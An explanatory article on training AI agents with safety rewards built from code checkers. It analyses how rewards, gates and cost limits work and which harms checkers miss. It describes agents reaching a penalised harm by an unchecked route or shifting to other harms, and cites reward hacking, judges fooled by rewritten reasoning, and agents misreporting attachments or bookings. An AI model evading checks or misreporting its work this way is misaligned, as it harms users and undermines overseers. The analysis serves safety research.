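# Training AI agents with safety rewards that check only some harms

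## Background: agents, reinforcement learning and safety checks written in code

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools to run commands, edit files, search records or send email. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of the reward usually measures whether the agent finished the task. To discourage damage along the way, developers can add a safety reward, which checkers can compute with few resources. A checker is code that tests for one stated harm, such as the deletion of a protected file, and returns pass or fail. Checkers cover only the harms, and the ways of causing them, that someone specified. An agent with a command line and a mailbox can cause many other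 harms without changing its reward.

### The agent loop

Anthropic distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses the next step and tool, from workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the order of steps in advance. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a shorter definition at one of the company's workshops: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". On each pass, the model writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads that result before its next call. Earlier steps stay in the conversation, which gives the agent a short-term memory.

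For example, an office agent might have access to a company's email and shared drive. A manager asks it to send the quarterly report to the finance team. The agent searches the drive, opens the file, writes an email, sends it and tells the manager that the job is done. Its developers wrote a single checker, which fails any attempt that sends email to an address outside the company.

Such an attempt produces a trajectory and an environment state, both of which a checker can read. The trajectory records the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. The environment state is what the attempt leaves behind, in this case the files on the drive, the sent mail and the sharing settings. Either can differ from the agent's own account. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), one agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached when its tool call included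 no attachment. Another put flight times and a "confirmed" status into a real calendar for a booking it had never verified.

### How training changes the policy

The agent's policy is its learned tendency to choose each possible action in each situation. To change it, the training software has the current policy attempt the same task several times, scores every attempt and compares the scores. The method behind most of the work below is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It gives each attempt an advantage, which in its simplest form is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of its group:

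advantage of attempt *i* = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)

A positive advantage raises the probability of what the agent did in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it. Many versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this with groups of eight attempts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies by a fixed number, because the division becomes unstable when the rewards in a group barely differ.

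Wang and colleagues' training assigns one advantage to the whole attempt, so every word the agent wrote receives the same value, whichever step earned it. A harmful command in an otherwise successful attempt therefore gets credit for the success, unless the reward includes a penalty for it.

### Penalty, gate and cost limit

The simplest way to make a check count is to subtract a penalty. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small agent with

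reward = *R*(task) − λ · *I*

where *I* is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point in the trajectory and 0 otherwise, and λ, the size of the penalty, is 1. Shen built the tasks so that breaking the rule paid: an agent that made more external requests than its allowance permitted got more real work done. The best rule-abiding attempt then outscores the best violation only if λ exceeds the difference between their task rewards. A smaller penalty just sets a price. On restricted tasks the untrained model broke the rule in 27.1% of 48 attempts. Training on task reward alone raised the figure to 75.0%, and training with the penalty brought it down to 8.3%, at the cost of most of the extra work (0.689 against 0.908 on Shen's scale, with the untrained model at 0.675). So penalties can work well on what they measure. In these environments, though, the code that runs the simulated world also defines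 the violation, and a real office offers no such guarantee.

Suppose the office agent's developers set the penalty at 2, and the agent makes four attempts at sending the report. The report reaches the finance team in all four.

| Attempt | Task reward | Penalty | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the report to the team | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Looks up the team's addresses, then emails the report | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
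| Emails the team and copies in an outside address | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Opens the folder to anyone on the internet and emails the team a link | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |

The mean is 0.5. The fourth attempt made the report public, yet it receives the same upward push as the two safe ones. Without the safety reward, all four attempts would have scored 1, every advantage would have been zero, and this step would not have changed the policy. The upward push on the public link therefore comes entirely from the penalty on the outside email. Whether the trained agent then opens more folders to the public depends on factors not shown in the table, mainly how often it did so before and whether learning to avoid outside email also teaches it to avoid public links.

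A gate is harsher than a penalty because any violation sets the whole reward to zero. Wang and colleagues used one to train a tutoring agent that keeps a student's files, practice records and learner profile. In one case, a student asks for help with conditional probability and for a handout. The untrained model saves a clear, accurate handout, but then logs a learning event, which automatically updates the student's profile even though the student has submitted no work. The untrained model's content passed assessment in 169 of 180 trials, but in 77 of those the model failed on what it had changed or on the order in which it had worked.

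Their training runs each attempt in an isolated copy of the workspace and takes a snapshot of the state around every tool call, so that damage the agent later overwrites still shows. Code then compares the snapshots with a private list of required results and forbidden changes. The reward is

*R* = (1 − *C*) × (0.35 *T* + 0.35 *P* + 0.30 *J*)

*C* is 1 if the code finds a critical violation, such as an edit to a protected file or a duplicate record of a student's attempt. *T* is the share of required effects that the agent satisfied, and *P* is the share of ordering rules that it satisfied. *J* is a quality score from a judge, a language model that grades in place of fixed code. The judge reads the saved files and tool results rather than relying on the agent's claims about them.

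After 250 training updates, failures of required state checks fell from 63 to 1 in 180 trials, unwanted side effects fell from 84 to 18, and the weighted rate of full success rose from 51.47% to 80.74%. Successes rose from 13 to 30 out of 30 on tasks where the agent only had to leave the profile alone, but stayed at 12 out of 30 on tasks where it had to read the student's history and then update the profile. Wang and colleagues did not train with the parts of the reward separated, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the gate. Their benchmark also applies the same families of check as the reward, so the fall from 63 to 1 shows a reduction only in the kinds of harm that were checked.

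With a gate, the office agent's four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 1. The public link comes out above average again.

The remaining option is to limit the average amount of violation. The designer sets how much to tolerate, say one outside email in a hundred attempts, and the training software adjusts the weight on violations to meet that limit. *SafeDojo* (2026), which applies this idea to robot control, raises the weight when the average exceeds the limit, so that unsafe attempts count for more. The limit applies to the average because a limit on every response is hard to enforce with neural networks, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains.

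Such limits need to be combined with GRPO carefully. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026) found that if the software adds reward and cost together before normalising within the group, changing one weight also changes the influence of every other term. The office example is an extreme case. For any penalty λ, the four scores are 1, 1, 1 − λ and 1, and their sample standard deviation is λ/2, so the advantages after division are always +0.5 and −1.5. In a group like this one, a penalty of 200 therefore has the same effect on training as a penalty of 2. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports this cancellation in models that handle images and text. Its corrected method, which also fixes a bias in the harm scorer, cut harm on held-out tests from 8.9% under standard GRPO to 4.8%. Corrections of this kind do not affect the public link, because its measured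 cost is zero.

### Why designers like code, and what code can express

Code takes almost no compute to run and returns the same verdict each time. Weng and colleagues scored the same sets of responses ten times, using language-model judges with and without code checks. A response's advantage changed sign between runs 18.6% of the time with judges alone, compared with 11.8% when code checks were added. Shen also prefers checks to a judge's opaque verdict because a failed check points to a particular event that a reviewer can inspect.

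The agent's explanations also have no effect on checks written in code, but they can mislead language-model judges. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote agents' written reasoning without changing their actions, which raised judges' false positive rates by up to 90%. Judges also miss things that do not show on a screen. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of grader with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. Code that read the applications' internal state agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a language-model judge agreed on 95. Before the code was repaired, its agreement rate was 85.2%. Another reason to use code is specific to training. DeepSeek's developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks when training the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), because large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit such reward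 models.

Code can check only some kinds of rules. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, extracted 1,759 rules from the contributor guides of twelve open-source software projects. Of these, 989 concerned something a program could inspect, such as a file change or a command. After dropping rules that were optional, outside a contributor's control or otherwise unsuitable, they had 823 working checkers, fewer than half the number of original rules. A typical remaining rule limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. Rules in software guides are relatively easy to turn into code because much of what they regulate is already text in a fixed format.

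Weng and colleagues' pipeline shows where the losses occur. They train models to answer open-ended prompts, many of which contain hard requirements. A language model first extracts only the requirements on a fixed list of types: word and paragraph counts, required or forbidden keywords, language, opening and closing text, format, and punctuation. A second step turns each requirement into a short Python program and runs it once on a test input. If the program fails, the model rewrites it up to three times, and the pipeline discards it if it still fails. The reward includes the share of surviving checks that a response passes, along with scores from judges. The pipeline never writes code for requirements about meaning, fact or style, so the judges must assess those.

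Harms also differ in how easily code can check for them. "Send no email outside the company" is easy to check, because the code only has to test whether each address ends in the company's domain. "Do not expose confidential information" has no such test, so a developer who wants to write it as code must replace it with particular events, such as sending an email outside the company.

Safety training in commercial products can be just as specific. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding agent that sometimes destroyed data when it came across a user's edits. During training, a simulated user made conflicting edits, and the agent earned reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI does not say whether code or a judge checked for this. The reward covered one way of losing data, but the system card lists several others, including commands that delete whole folders.

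An older method, described by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a policy on refusing dangerous requests into explicit yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology". A language model graded responses against these statements, and a weighted sum of its answers was added to the ordinary reward. Despite the method's name, the grader is therefore a judge in the terms used here. Its accuracy ranged from 43.78% for the smallest model to 93.63% for the largest. The trained model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for training on human feedback. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4. The method governed what a chatbot said, while later work such as *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026)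 uses judges with agents that act through tools.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A reward computed from checkers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, before training, sending few outside emails may be a fair sign that an agent is careful, but it is a much weaker sign once training has selected for that behavior. The corresponding failure in a trained system is reward hacking, where the system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward.

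The formal definition is stricter. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that makes the true objective worse. A harm can become more common without meeting this definition. Suppose an oracle, a fuller measure of harm that is never used in training, also deducts 2 points for the public link. The four office attempts then average 0. If training eliminates the outside email and leaves the other three attempts equally likely, the oracle's average rises to 1/3. By the strict definition, no reward hacking has occurred, even though the public link has gone from a quarter of attempts to a third.

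## What a harm checker covers and what it misses

The public link in the office example escapes because the only checker looks at email addresses. Coverage measures how much harm the checks do catch. It is the probability that at least one check fires, given that an attempt did harm and given the policy that produced it:

coverage(π) = P(some check fires | harm, π)

π stands for the policy, and an attempt counts as harmful if the oracle finds harm in it, regardless of what the checks report. In the office example, the outside email and the public link were both harmful, but the checker fires only on the email, so coverage is 1/2. False alarms do not affect coverage, so a check that fired on every attempt would have perfect coverage even though it would be useless.

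### One checker, different agents

Sorting harmful attempts by route, meaning the particular way in which the agent caused the harm, splits coverage into two parts:

coverage(π) = Σᵣ P(route *r* | harm, π) × P(some check fires | route *r*)

Coverage depends on both the checker's code and the agent's habits. Developers largely settle what the checker detects when they write the code, but training is meant to change the agent's habits, so a coverage figure measured before training may not hold afterwards. In the office example, the checker catches the outside email but misses the public link. If training eliminates the email, the link is the only harm left, and coverage drops from 1/2 to 0 even though the checker hasn't changed.

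Results for different models on the same tasks show how much the figure can vary. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave 356 tasks to agents built on seven models. The agents had a real command line, file system and browser, and some tasks added simulated colleagues with their own aims. For each task, a Python script checked the final state of the environment for particular harms, such as the deletion of a protected file. GPT-4.1 separately read and judged each trajectory. The percentages in the table are based only on attempts in which the agent got far enough to be able to do harm.

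| Model | Script found harm | Judge found harm | Only the script found harm | Script's share of all harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.2 | 52.6 | 13.8 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 15.0 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 32.9 | 51.2 | 9.2 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.8 | 62.8 | 6.7 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.4 | 62.2 | 6.9 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 65.8 | 5.7 | 46 |
| o3-mini | 32.3 | 72.7 | 6.6 | 41 |

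The last column is calculated from the others, counting an attempt as harmful if either method found harm. On that basis, the same scripts caught 79% of GPT-5's harmful attempts but only 41% of o3-mini's. The equal totals for Claude Sonnet 4 don't mean the two methods agreed, since the script and the judge each found harm in 15% of attempts where the other did not.

These shares are rough. The judge also counts failed attempts at harm, which leave nothing in the final state for a script to find. Excluding these would raise the scripts' share. Counting harms that both methods missed would lower it, and there were probably many, because people labelled 71.7% of a sample of GPT-4o's attempts unsafe, while the judge labelled only 35.9% unsafe.

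Vijayvargiya and colleagues add that a script often needed several rewrites, based on what agents did, before it was robust. Scripts made this way fit the behaviour their writers saw. A different agent, or the same agent after more training, may do the same damage in a way that none of the rewrites covers.

### Five kinds of gap

Harms escape checks for different reasons, and a longer list of checks deals with only some of them.

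A checker can miss a harm because nobody listed it. The *OpenAgentSafety* scripts test for changes to things like files, databases and websites, but not for whether writing is offensive or unfair. In one task, GPT-4o wrote discriminatory explanations that only a judge could have caught.

A check can also target the right harm but test for only one way of causing it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 3,876 tasks that try to draw agents into harm in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and PayPal. Each task has its own hand-designed check of the environment state, for instance whether an unauthorised transaction went through. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) reused some of these checks on tasks with altered instructions. In one task, the agent copies a user's access log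 without permission. The check looks for the copy in one particular place, so it reported no harm when the instruction named a different folder.

In other cases the evidence is in a record that the checker never reads. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that modified a system file. The change did not appear on the screen, and only a comparison of file records from before and after the step revealed it. In a second case the agent handled sensitive bank account information but did not change the system files, so only the model that judged screenshots raised an alarm. Deletions cause a similar problem for checks that run only at the end. A judge in the study by Setia and colleagues could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, because it could not see the delete command in the trajectory. Snapshots taken around every tool call, like those Wang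 and colleagues used for their tutoring agent, would have shown whether the file had existed.

A checker can also miss harm that appears only after it inspects the machine. Setia and colleagues include a task in which the agent sets up a keylogger, a program that records what a user types. In one version, the effect had not yet appeared when the judge inspected the machine, so the judge found nothing wrong. A checker can address this by treating the preparation as the harm. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, does this for changes that outlast the session, such as a scheduled job or an edited startup file. This works only for the kinds of preparation that the designers thought of.

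The remaining gap is in scope, where a check reads the right kind of record but doesn't cover the place where the damage occurs. In the DecodingTrust browser tasks, data sits both on the website and in the browser's profile, which includes saved passwords and payment cards. Every fixed check reads the profile and none reads the site. *SABER* is limited at the network because its agents talk to simulated servers, which keeps real data safe but hides what a leak would have led to afterwards.

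Whether an escape counts as an unlisted harm or another route to a listed one depends on how broadly the developers described the harm. The public link is another route if the office agent's developers meant to keep the report inside the company, but an unlisted harm if they meant only to stop outside email. The distinction affects how to repair the checker, because a check on who can open the report would catch both the email and the link, while another rule about email addresses would still miss the link.

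### Changing the route and nothing else

Setia and colleagues measured the second kind of gap. They took two environments from the platform of Chen and colleagues, a command-line file system and a web browser. They kept each task's setup and fixed check as published but rewrote the instruction. The variants ask for the same underlying harm by a different route, such as another folder, another file name or an encoded copy. Some variants state an intention without naming a target, and some tasks keep the original route as a control. Because the check stays the same, the variants it doesn't flag show how much it depends on the route.

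They also needed to know whether harm had actually occurred, so they wrote an independent oracle. It inspects the live environment with administrator access, undoes any encoding that the variant introduced, and does not use the fixed check or a judge. In the browser, the oracle is ordinary code that searches every data store and counts an entry as destroyed if it is missing or altered.

Three judges then examined each attempt. All used the same model, general definition of harm and reasoning setting, and none was told which harm the task contained. The trajectory judge read the instruction, the tool calls and the agent's final message. The state judge had read-only tools for exploring the environment but could not see the trajectory. The third judge had both the trajectory and the tools.

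The table counts right verdicts on the 45 file-system attempts, 44 of which did harm.

| Route | Attempts | Fixed check | Trajectory judge | State judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original route | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Different folder | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Encoded content | 7 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Different mechanism | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Different file name | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| No target named | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
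| Other variants | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The fixed checks were right 7 out of 8 times on the original route and 2 out of 37 times on all other routes combined. They caught 8 of the 44 file-system harms (18%), while the state judge caught 39 and the trajectory judge caught 30.

The fixed checks did much better in the browser, catching 15 of 22 harms, or 68%. Most of the improvement comes from the mix of attempts. The checks caught all 15 harms that took the original route and none of the other seven, in which the agent, for example, overwrote a saved entry or put a decoy payment card in place of the user's. If more of the attempts had involved overwriting, the same checks would have scored as badly as those on the file system. Both the 18% and the 68% depend on which variants Setia and colleagues chose to build, so neither can be used to predict what the checks would catch if an agent picked its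 own routes.

The variants with no named target come closer to that situation because they leave the agent some choice. The fixed check was right on one of the four attempts, while the trajectory judge and both judges with access to the state were right on all four. These attempts therefore favour judges over fixed checks, but they don't favour one kind of evidence over the other.

For a wider comparison of the two kinds of evidence, Setia and colleagues added OS-Harm, a benchmark that Kuntz and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 150 recorded attempts at computer tasks, 61 of which human annotators marked as unsafe. Some involve a user with bad intentions, some an instruction planted in a document or web page, and some a plain mistake by the agent. Together the three collections contain 127 confirmed harms:

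| | Trajectory judge caught it | Trajectory judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **State judge caught it** | 66 | 33 |
| **State judge missed it** | 10 | 18 |

The state judge caught 78% of the harms and the trajectory judge caught 60%. Together they caught 86%. Many of the 33 harms that only the state judge caught involved a changed route that left the trajectory looking routine. In the decoy card case, which is typical, the trajectory records that the agent wrote a card to the profile, but that entry doesn't show that the user's own card is gone.

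Of the 10 harms that only the trajectory judge caught, 8 come from OS-Harm. In these, the agent followed an instruction it should have refused but left the environment unchanged, so the state judge had nothing to detect. The label on one of the other two is doubtful, because the suspicious entries in a system file may have been there before the agent started. On OS-Harm overall, the trajectory judge did slightly better than the state judge, at 67% against 64%. OS-Harm's human annotators also worked from trajectories, which may favour the trajectory judge.

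Both judges missed 18 harms, which shows that a judge cannot replace an oracle. OS-Harm's published judge, which receives the agent's reasoning at each step and a caption of the final screen, caught 39 of the 61 unsafe attempts.

Giving one judge both kinds of evidence helped with two difficult file-system cases, the delayed keylogger and the deleted file. On OS-Harm, though, this combined judge caught 69% of harms, while two separate judges caught 77% when an attempt counted as harmful if either judge said so. In the other two environments, the separate judges were ahead by only one or two harms. Having the trajectory seems to make a judge investigate less. The combined judge made 12.6 tool calls per OS-Harm attempt, against 24.1 for the state judge with the same model and budget. In one payment-card task, the fixed check and the state judge both found the harm, but the combined judge reported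 none.

Setia and colleagues used small samples. They ran each variant once, with a single agent model in each environment, and did not repeat the judging to see whether verdicts were stable. Their variants also target checks that look for a specific folder, file name or encoding. A check that compared the whole file system before and after would detect a stolen file in a new folder, provided it monitored that folder. The experiment is therefore good evidence that narrow checks fail when an agent causes the same harm by a different route, but it provides only weak evidence of how much harm a broader set of rules would miss.

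### What a judge adds to broader rules

Hu and colleagues applied broader rules to a much larger set of attempts, running 13 models on 716 coding tasks. Each task had its own isolated project. General rules check every task for destructive file changes, leaks of sensitive data and unauthorised changes to access. Patterns written for each task then match particular commands and tool calls. A language-model judge also reads the whole attempt and can add violations, but it cannot cancel one that a rule has found.

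In one task, a user asks the agent to clear one project's old files from a cache that several projects share. The agent has a slow tool that moves only that project's files and a fast one that wipes the entire cache. The task's own list of harmful actions includes the fast tool but no shell commands. If an agent wiped the cache with a shell command instead, only the general rules or the judge could catch it.

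Of 6,015 harmful attempts, the rules caught 4,198, or 69.8%. Only the judge caught the other 1,817. These include dangerous advice that the agent gave without acting on it, changes that were harmful only in context, and harm that built up from steps that each looked reasonable. Models differ greatly in how often they cause this last kind of harm, which occurred in 5.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts and 37.6% of DeepSeek-R1's, excluding attempts that Hu and colleagues attributed to incapability. The 69.8% is an average over 13 policies, and the share for any one policy may be quite different.

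It is also likely to be too high, because the 6,015 leaves out any harm that both the rules and the judge missed. In Setia and colleagues' results, for example, the two judges found only 109 of the 127 harms identified once the oracle and human labels were included. Measured against those 109 alone, the state judge would have appeared to catch 91% of harms, when it actually caught 78%.

A human audit by Hu and colleagues found that such double misses occur. Reviewers checked 360 of the decisions involving the judge and agreed with the final label on 350. In one of the disagreements, Claude Opus 4.6 had removed password authentication from a database in a workspace with signs of being a live production system, and neither the rules nor the judge had flagged it. The audit also found an error in the other direction, where the automatic label counted a dangerous command as harm although the agent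 had only quoted it in a diagnostic message.

Rules can depend less on how the agent acts if they check for any change. On phones, Sun and colleagues compute a short digital fingerprint of system files' size, owner and modification time at every step. Any change to a monitored file alters the fingerprint, however the agent made it. The same component searches the text on screen for sensitive terms and patterns such as credit card numbers. A model then judges the screenshots and actions, and the system raises an alarm if either the rules or the model flags a problem.

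Sun and colleagues tested the combined system on 204 recorded attempts, half of them unsafe. Task-specific rules borrowed from an earlier phone benchmark were right 54.5% of the time, little better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge was right 60.2% of the time, and the combined system using the same model was right 71.7% of the time. Accuracy doesn't separate missed harms from false alarms, but they also report F1, which combines the share of harms caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Together, the two measures imply that the borrowed rules and the judge alone each caught about half of the unsafe attempts, while the combined system caught about three quarters.

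The general state check and the judge seem to catch largely different harms. When Sun and colleagues required both to flag an attempt before counting it as unsafe, the F1 score fell from 70.2 to 52.8. Requiring only one of them to flag it brings more false alarms, and an agent's own account can mislead judges that read it.

Their comparison doesn't show where the gain comes from. The two parts of the system use different evidence, and one is fixed code while the other is a model, so either difference could explain why they complement each other. Setia and colleagues removed the second difference by using the same model for every judge, and the state and trajectory judges still missed different harms. At least part of the gain therefore comes from checking more than one kind of evidence.

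## Four things that can happen to unchecked harms

Even state checks and judges together miss some harm, and a safety reward based on them does not penalise the agent for what they miss. Training can affect the missed harms in four ways. Generalised avoidance means that they become rarer because the agent has learned to avoid more than the checks cover. Persistence means that they continue about as often as they would have without the safety reward. A route change means that the agent causes the checked harm in a way the checker does not recognise. Displacement means that the agent causes a different, unchecked harm more often because the checked one now reduces its reward.

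Suppose the office agent's developers want to keep the quarterly report inside the company, so a public link to it counts as another route to the harm they are checking for. Suppose the agent also sometimes saves the new report over last quarter's, which destroys a file but discloses nothing. The table gives invented counts per 100 attempts, where each attempt causes at most one harm. The control run starts from the same agent and uses the same tasks and amount of training, but rewards only task success.

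| | Outside email (checked) | Public link | Old report overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control run | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Generalised avoidance | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Persistence | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Route change | 1 | 25 | 10 |
| Displacement | 1 | 10 | 25 |

The checker fires once per 100 attempts in all four cases, so its count cannot distinguish them. A total harm score cannot distinguish route change from displacement, since both total 36. Telling them apart requires an oracle or a set of held-out checks that records which harm occurred and by which route, for both the trained agent and the control. Real results may also be mixed. For example, public links may become more common while overwriting becomes less common.

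When the counts for every harm are low, developers also need the agent's rates of refusal and task success. An agent that refuses half its tasks will disclose and overwrite less, even if it has learned nothing about confidentiality.

### Why the comparison needs a control run

The unchecked share of the remaining harm rises whenever the checks work. In the control run it is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Under persistence it is 20 out of 21, or 95%, although the amount of unchecked harm is the same. Under generalised avoidance it is 5 out of 6, or 83%, even though unchecked harm has fallen by three quarters. Coverage is one minus this share, so a drop in coverage after training is no evidence of route change or displacement. The relevant measure is the rate of unchecked harm per attempt.

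The starting agent is also the wrong baseline, because training for task success can raise harm rates by itself, as it did in Shen's environments. For example, an unchecked harm might rise from 25% to 75% of attempts in a control run without the safety reward, but only to 50% in a run with it. The 50% rate is double the starting rate, which looks like displacement, but it is a third lower than the control rate. Displacement means that the safety reward caused the increase, so showing it requires a comparison with a run without that reward.

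Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, used a control of this kind to study a habit that the reward did not check. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. In most runs, each question came with a user's hint, and the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The control run had no hints. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test. Models from the 10%, 25% and no-hint runs hardly responded to them. All the runs used the same underlying problems, so practice at arithmetic cannot explain the difference.

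A single control run may not be enough, because a gap between one safety-trained agent and one control could be due to chance. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the AI safety research group Geodesic, a simulated agent chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same top reward and start out equally likely. Twenty runs from this starting point ended with very different preferences between those two actions, because an action that happened to be chosen early gained a lead. Soubki and colleagues, for example, trained three models per condition.

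### What the standard formula predicts

Unchecked harm can rise even if the agent never looks for a loophole. The rise follows from a common training objective, the average reward minus a cost for moving away from the starting policy:

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

Here *y* is a possible outcome of an attempt, *r*(*y*) is its reward, π₀ is the starting policy and π is the policy in training. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

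*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a constant *k* enters the calculation. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) is zero:

*r*(*y*) − β(log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1) + *k* = 0

Solving for π(*y*) gives

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Training multiplies each outcome's starting probability by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007).

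The following example and its numbers are the author's own illustration, not experimental results. The office agent can deliver the report safely, send it through an old mailing list that includes an outsider, post a public link, or fail harmlessly. The mailing list and the link are harmful shortcuts that still complete the task. Completing the task adds 1 to the reward, a check that fires subtracts 2, and β is 0.5.

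| Outcome | Start | Reward with the check | Multiplier | Trained with the check | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 30% | 1 | 7.39 | 67.3% | 40.5% |
| Outside email (checked) | 30% | −1 | 0.14 | 1.2% | 40.5% |
| Public link (unchecked) | 10% | 1 | 7.39 | 22.4% | 13.5% |
| Harmless failure | 30% | 0 | 1 | 9.1% | 5.5% |

For the public link, 10% times 7.39 is 0.739. Dividing that by 3.296, the sum of all four products, gives 22.4%. Without the check, the outside email gets the same multiplier as the other successes.

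The safety reward cuts total harm from 54.0% to 23.6%, but it raises public links from 13.5% to 22.4% and lowers coverage from 75% to about 5%. Outside emails fall by 39.3 percentage points while links rise by 8.9, so the reward reduces harm overall unless a public link is more than 4.4 times as bad as an outside email. Detecting the rise in links reliably would take nearly 300 attempts from each agent.

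Removing the task reward separates two causes of the rise. With the penalty alone, public links rise from 10% to 14.2%, even though the penalty does not favour them. It nearly eliminates outside email, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, every other outcome grows in proportion. The remaining increase, to 22.4%, comes from task pressure, which moves probability from harmless failure to anything that completes the task, safe or not.

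For any outcome that the check does not flag, the formula implies

rate with the check = control rate ÷ (1 − *c*(1 − exp(−λ/β)))

where λ is the penalty and *c* is how often the control agent sets off the check. In the illustration *c* is 40.5%, and every unflagged outcome becomes 1.66 times as common. Raising the penalty from 2 to 200 would increase that factor only to 1.68. The control agent's own habits matter far more. If it set off the check in 1% of attempts, public links could grow by only about a hundredth of their existing rate, too little for most experiments to detect. So rescaling is a serious worry only where the checked harm would otherwise be common. It doesn't require the two harms to compete for a shared resource, as the best-known theorem on omitted attributes does.

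The formula also suggests a sharper test for real runs, which is to compare the share of public links among attempts in which the check did not fire. This share is 22.7% in both trained columns of the table. If a safety-trained agent's share is clearly higher than its control's, the agent has shifted towards links by more than rescaling can explain. A clearly lower share suggests broader avoidance, provided that the agent is not failing or refusing more often.

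This test can also reveal when an agent only appears to have generalised its avoidance. Suppose the agent tends to overwrite old reports in the same attempts where it emails outsiders. Penalising the email will then make overwriting rarer too, even if the agent has learned nothing about overwriting. But the overwriting rate among unflagged attempts will stay the same.

All of this assumes that a public link earns as much as a safe delivery. If the link earned 1.5, perhaps because the reward favours speed, it would end at 44.0% instead of 22.4%. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) works out a comparable case from a real model's probabilities. The model answered trivia questions after a user had voiced a wrong belief, and could give only the correct answer or the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time. The formula raises this error rate to 37.7% when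 the judge rewards agreement with the user.

The same researchers also ran actual training on clinical notes, using a judge that rewarded documented vital signs. They first revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from the untrained model, which seldom invents vital signs. After training, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs still rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. The reward actively favoured the unmeasured harm in this case, so we can infer little from the result about checks that merely ignore a harm.

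### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the optimum, but real training may stop well short of it or move towards a different result. In the formula, safe deliveries stay three times as common as public links, as they were at the start, but actual updates need not preserve that ratio. As Geodesic explains, the push on an action depends on its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so the more common of two equally rewarded actions gains faster. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an idealised form of training with no cost for leaving the starting policy. Under those conditions, safe deliveries would become more than three times as common as public links, and the formula's 22.4% may be too pessimistic. For an agent that began with more public links than safe deliveries, the formula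 would be too optimistic.

Penalties favour common behaviour too. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that when training penalises a word the model has produced, the update raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probability. Those scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the most likely alternative becomes more likely relative to the rest. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a strong form of this, the "squeezing effect", in which most of the removed probability goes to the output that was already most likely. The effect is worse when the penalised output was rare.

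This can be useful. Zhu and colleagues trained models on mathematics using only penalties for wrong answers. The results often matched those of methods that also reward right answers, because the models already gave some probability to good alternatives. For the office agent, the outcome depends heavily on what it usually does when it isn't emailing an outsider.

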